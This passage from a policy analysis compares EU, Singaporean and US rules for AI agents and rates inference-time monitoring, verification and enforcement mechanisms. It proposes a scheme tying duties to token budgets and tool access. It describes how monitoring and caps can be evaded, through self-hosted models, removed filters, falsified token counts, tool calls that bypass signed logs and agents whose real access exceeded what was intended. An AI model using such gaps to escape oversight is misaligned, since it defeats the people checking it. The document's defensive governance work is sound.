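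Recital 111 doesn't name inference compute, though it lists only examples and "scalability" might cover it. Designation places the same duties on the developer regardless of whether a customer wants a single reply, as in run A of the opening example, or 50 million tokens and stored credentials, as in run C. The Commission says the Act's existing definitions cover agents, but calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

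### What the Code of Practice requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how developers should manage systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary and doesn't conclusively prove that a developer complies with the Act. According to the Commission, a developer that doesn't follow the Code must show that it complies by other adequate means. The Act's duties therefore apply whether or not a developer follows the Code, which describes one way to meet them.

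The chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk and not to AI systems built on those models. Developers must still consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and "the computing resources available at inference time". Several of its measures follow from this:

- **Tests during development and use:** Developers run lighter tests at trigger points they choose and justify. A trigger can be a date or an amount of training compute, but also an amount of inference compute.
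- **Safety margin:** When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to leave room for error, including the possibility that its tests failed to bring out everything the model can do.
- **Report to the AI Office:** The developer describes how it elicited the model's abilities and what resources its testers had. It also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
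- **Limits of the safety argument:** The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

These requirements would supply many of the details missing from OpenAI's published test settings for GPT-6 Astra, but mainly to the AI Office. This is because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

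A developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. The Code's examples include changes in capability through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so. Developers of the most capable models must also update their reports at least every six months, with some exceptions.

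Suppose a developer plans to add an effort level that lets agents work productively for five times as long. If the change would materially weaken its safety case, the developer must reassess before adding it. If customers get the same result by writing a better scaffold, the duty to reassess starts only when the developer becomes aware of the change.

The Code doesn't put a number on "materially", but a developer could use a capability curve to set one. AISI's hypothetical cyber model passes a danger threshold of 20% at about 14 million tokens. Its developer could state in the report that the safety case holds only up to 10 million tokens with the tools tested. A larger budget would then trigger an update without any argument over what counts as material. Scores on the medical questions level off early, so a larger budget there wouldn't require a new report.

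The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 29 days to contact Services Australia after documenting the breach. But a similar deadline wouldn't necessarily have helped Services Australia, because reports under the Code go to regulators, not the victim.

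### Rules for the companies that deploy agents

Singapore's digital ministry announced guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The guidance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

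The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the government agency that regulates digital media and communications. It separates an agent's action-space, which is everything the agent can do with its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which is how much it can decide for itself. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how often people intervene. For example, an agent that can search every file but change nothing may have a lot of autonomy in a small action-space.

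IMDA lists factors that make an agent riskier, such as access to sensitive data, write permission, actions that are hard to reverse and contact with outside systems. The list also includes the complexity of the task, but not token budgets.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn such factors into rules. Dayos, a business software firm, replaced its internal IT request system with an agent. The firm scored each type of request by the harm an error would cause, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic.

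| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with audits of a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, live software releases | Nothing |

This reserves engineers' attention for the requests where a mistake matters most. However, Dayos may underestimate the risk of the first group. The company treats these actions as fully reversible, but if the agent gives a stranger access to an account, cancelling the access doesn't recover files the stranger has copied. The case study shows that one firm found the system practical, but it gives no error rate, so it doesn't show that the system is safe.

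In the US, any guidance on agents from NIST, the federal standards institute, binds a company only if a law, contract or government buyer adopts it. California's SB 53 is binding, but whether it applies depends on training compute and revenue, which don't change with an agent's settings.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Binding? | Settings it takes into account | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, individual designation | Developers | Yes | Autonomy and tools, as criteria | Doesn't distinguish between customers |
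| EU Code of Practice | Developers of systemic-risk models | No, but the duties behind it are | Inference compute and tools, in tests and updates | Doesn't cover deployers |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | No | Tools, permissions and human approval | No token budgets |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Yes | None in its trigger | Same trigger at any budget |

None of these instruments requires a deployer to reassess an agent just because the deployer has raised the token budget or added a tool. The AI Act's closest duty is that a substantial modification to a high-risk system can require a new conformity assessment, but the agent in run C probably isn't a high-risk system.

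### Twenty mechanisms, fifteen in commercial use

A rule on settings also needs technology to carry it out. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the resulting evidence is true, and seven enforce limits. Ansari checked them against product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood in May.

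Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms got the top rating, "currently deployable". They include all seven enforcement mechanisms, such as rate limits, permissions and suspending a customer, and four of the six monitoring mechanisms. Four of the seven verification mechanisms also got the top rating, but not the three that would give the strongest cryptographic evidence.

The rating means a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. It doesn't mean the technology is accurate enough for a regulator, that an outsider can check it, or that it would withstand someone trying to defeat it. For example, Ansari rates capability test reports as deployable because providers offer tools that produce them. No provider signs the results in a way that would reveal later changes, so a reader still has to trust whoever ran the test.

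Ansari made the ratings alone. A second person rechecked seven of them, chosen at random, and agreed on five. On the other two, signed tool calls and visible reasoning, the second rater chose "near-term", one step below Ansari's rating. Using the second rater's ratings for both would reduce the headline count from fifteen mechanisms to thirteen. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The weighting penalises small disagreements less, and without it kappa is 0.53. Seven ratings are too few for either figure to mean much, and nobody rechecked the other thirteen ratings.

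The adversary analysis matters more for policy than the headline number. Ansari asked whether each of the twenty mechanisms would be adequate against a developer, deployer, user or fine-tuner with low, medium or state-level resources. The table shows how many would be adequate against users and deployers.

| Adversary's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
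| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| State-level | 3 | 0 |

A user has to access a model through the provider's systems, where the provider can count tokens, filter output and close the account. A deployer with the resources of a state can run a model on its own chips, which lets the deployer remove the filters, report any token count it likes and ignore an order to stop.

Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective when the deployer is a state. Two of these three, attested hardware and signed tool calls, depend on cryptography. A state couldn't easily forge the signatures, but it might steal the signing keys or compromise the infrastructure behind them. The third, rate limits, works only if the state still needs a commercial provider to operate at the scale it wants.

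The ratings are one person's judgements about hypothetical opponents, and nobody tested the mechanisms against an attack. But the exact ratings don't affect the main conclusion that rules applied through commercial providers can't do much about someone who doesn't use them.

### Checking the settings a company reports

Suppose the company in run C tells a regulator that its agent had 50 million tokens, a browser and one stored password. The model provider's logs are the easiest place to start checking this claim. Providers already count input, output, reasoning and cached tokens separately and link them to an account. An investigator could compare these counts with the company's record and see whether the agent used 50 million tokens or 500 million.

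These logs can't show whether a tool's reported result was genuine, and they don't cover work the company did with another provider or on its own hardware. They may also be deleted too soon. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, that Google's standard period is 90 days, and that some OpenAI customers can arrange for it to retain nothing. Services Australia learned of its breach after 83 days, by which time a 30-day log would have been deleted. Billing records may be kept longer, but they contain much less detail.

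Signed records can show whether someone has altered the evidence. A provider computes a signature from the text of a model's tool request and a secret key, and the signature no longer matches if anyone changes the request. Google signs tool requests from its Gemini 3 models, and Anthropic signs the model's reasoning. Both do this mainly so that their own systems can recognise the text when a scaffold sends it back. An outsider generally can't check the signature without the provider's help.

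A signature on the request also doesn't show what happened next. For run C, a fuller record would work like this:

1. The model provider signs the agent's request to log in to a server.
2. The scaffold records whether its permissions allowed the request.
3. The tool provider signs the result, with the time.
4. Each entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous one, so that deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain.

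An investigator could then detect a changed or missing entry. The chain would still not include a tool call that bypassed it, such as one the agent made with a password it had found in a file. To find such a call, the server's owner would need to compare the record with its own logs.

Attested hardware could provide evidence about the settings themselves. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that signs a statement about the code it is running. If the scaffold ran inside one, a regulator could compare the signed statement with an approved version that stops at 10 million tokens, and so confirm the cap without reading the company's code or prompts. Cloud providers already sell machines with this feature, but none of the four that Ansari examined offers it through its standard interface for running models. Ansari expects that to take two to three years if regulators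 require it. The attestation would cover only the code inside the protected environment, so it would not rule out a second, uncapped agent running elsewhere.

Counting operations on the chip would make it harder to hide computation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that could serve as a starting point, but these are debugging tools that weren't designed to resist tampering. Purpose-built meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even an accurate count wouldn't show whether the chip was being used to repair a website or attack one.

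Ansari recommends aiming for tamper-evident systems instead of tamper-proof ones, as nuclear inspectors do. A company could still cheat, but it would risk leaving a broken seal or a record that doesn't match. That standard suits ordinary deployers, who have customers and licences to lose. Regulators have accepted weaker evidence for training compute. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures.

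### A scheme with three budgets and three kinds of access

A regulator could address both inference compute, as the Code does, and tools, as Singapore does. The following scheme is an illustration, with boundaries chosen to be easy to work with.

| Tokens per task | No tools, or reading chosen material | Closed sandbox | Internet, credentials or live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 million | Record | Record | Approve |
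| 1 to 10 million | Record | Retest | Approve |
| Over 10 million | Retest | Retest | Restrict |

The duties are:

- **Record:** The deployer keeps the agent's settings and token use, and logs any tool calls. This applies in every cell.
- **Retest:** Someone must have tested the model with at least this budget and similar tools. Usually this would be the developer, and one test would cover all its customers.
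- **Approve:** A named person approves each action that would be hard to undo. An agent that only searches the web would rarely need approval.
- **Restrict:** All the other duties apply. The deployer must also use narrow credentials, limit which addresses the agent can contact, and have a stop mechanism that it has tested.

The token count includes text resent on each turn, so a run that adds 2,000 tokens per turn reaches 1 million after about 31 turns and 10 million after about 100. Runs that continue the same task from saved files count together, so a deployer can't avoid a duty by restarting the agent.

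**Run A**, a single reply without tools, needs only a record. The provider's usage log would be enough, with no need to keep the text.

**Run B**, with 2.5 million tokens in a sandbox, needs a test. If the developer has published results for similar cyber tasks up to 50 million tokens, the company can rely on those and start work. If the developer tested only up to 1 million, the company has to use a smaller budget, ask for a longer test or run its own.

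**Run C**, with 50 million tokens, internet access and stored credentials, falls in the most demanding cell. The company would have to replace the stored credentials with ones that give access only to the faulty software, and a person would have to approve each change to the live system.

The company could also avoid the heaviest duties by splitting run C in two. An agent could spend its 50 million tokens finding and testing a repair in the sandbox, where the duty is to retest, and an employee could then install it. The agent would keep nearly all its compute and lose only the access that made run C dangerous. If the scheme led companies to work this way by default, that might do more good than the approvals.

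The scheme has to base duties on the access an agent actually has, which in Anthropic's cyber tests differed from the access intended. For OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA advises attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. A deployer could do this with a short script each time it changed the settings.

### Where the scheme runs into trouble

**Privacy.** A log of tool calls can reveal a company's plans or an employee's health. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, and notes that it is unsettled how much of this monitoring privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR allow. The scheme reduces the problem by requiring little more than token counts for ordinary chats. For agents with live access, the deployer could keep the detailed log, and an investigator would need a reported incident or a court order to see it. The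 deployer would still hold sensitive records that a thief could steal. That risk seems acceptable for agents that can move money or log in to other systems, but not for every conversation with a chatbot.

**Burden.** Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a month, 5% of them have live access, and each of those takes two actions that are hard to undo. At three minutes each, approving these 1,000 actions would take 50 hours a month, or about a third of one person's time. Approving all 20 actions in each of those runs would take 500 hours. These shares are invented, but they show why the approval duty should cover few actions. Anthropic's study found that people often approve dangerous commands, so the deployer should also have an automated checker.

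Small firms would depend on developers for tests, which would give developers some power over them. A developer could test only its own tools, leaving customers of rival tool providers to pay for their own tests. A regulator could prevent this by accepting tests of a general type of tool, such as a browser, instead of requiring a separate test for each product.

**Open-weight models.** Someone who downloads a model can ignore every cell in the table. A law-abiding company would still follow the rules on its own hardware, but a criminal wouldn't. The main safeguard therefore has to come before release, when the developer should test the model with the largest budget and live access. The EU Code already lists initially withholding the weights as a possible safety measure. Nothing in the scheme, including testing, helps with models that are already public.

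A threshold of 10 million tokens is arbitrary. For AISI's hypothetical cyber model, increasing the budget from 9.9 million to 10.1 million tokens would raise the success rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Most legal limits, including speed limits, are arbitrary in the same way, and a clear number is easier to follow than an instruction to use a reasonable budget. A more serious problem is that any fixed number will go out of date, because newer agents do more with the same budget.

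The law could instead set the token boundary from each model's capability curve, as a developer could do with its own review points. Developers would then have a reason to run weak tests, since a flatter curve would mean lighter duties for their customers, so outside evaluators would need to repeat some of the tests. The Code already commits developers to giving some evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

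The boundaries between kinds of access should stay useful longer than the token limits. A live password is at least as dangerous with next year's model as with this year's, and a deployer can tell whether it has issued one. Access would therefore be the better choice for a regulator limited to a single scale. But a rule based only on access would not cover an agent that spends 50 million tokens in a sealed sandbox writing an attack for a person to carry out.
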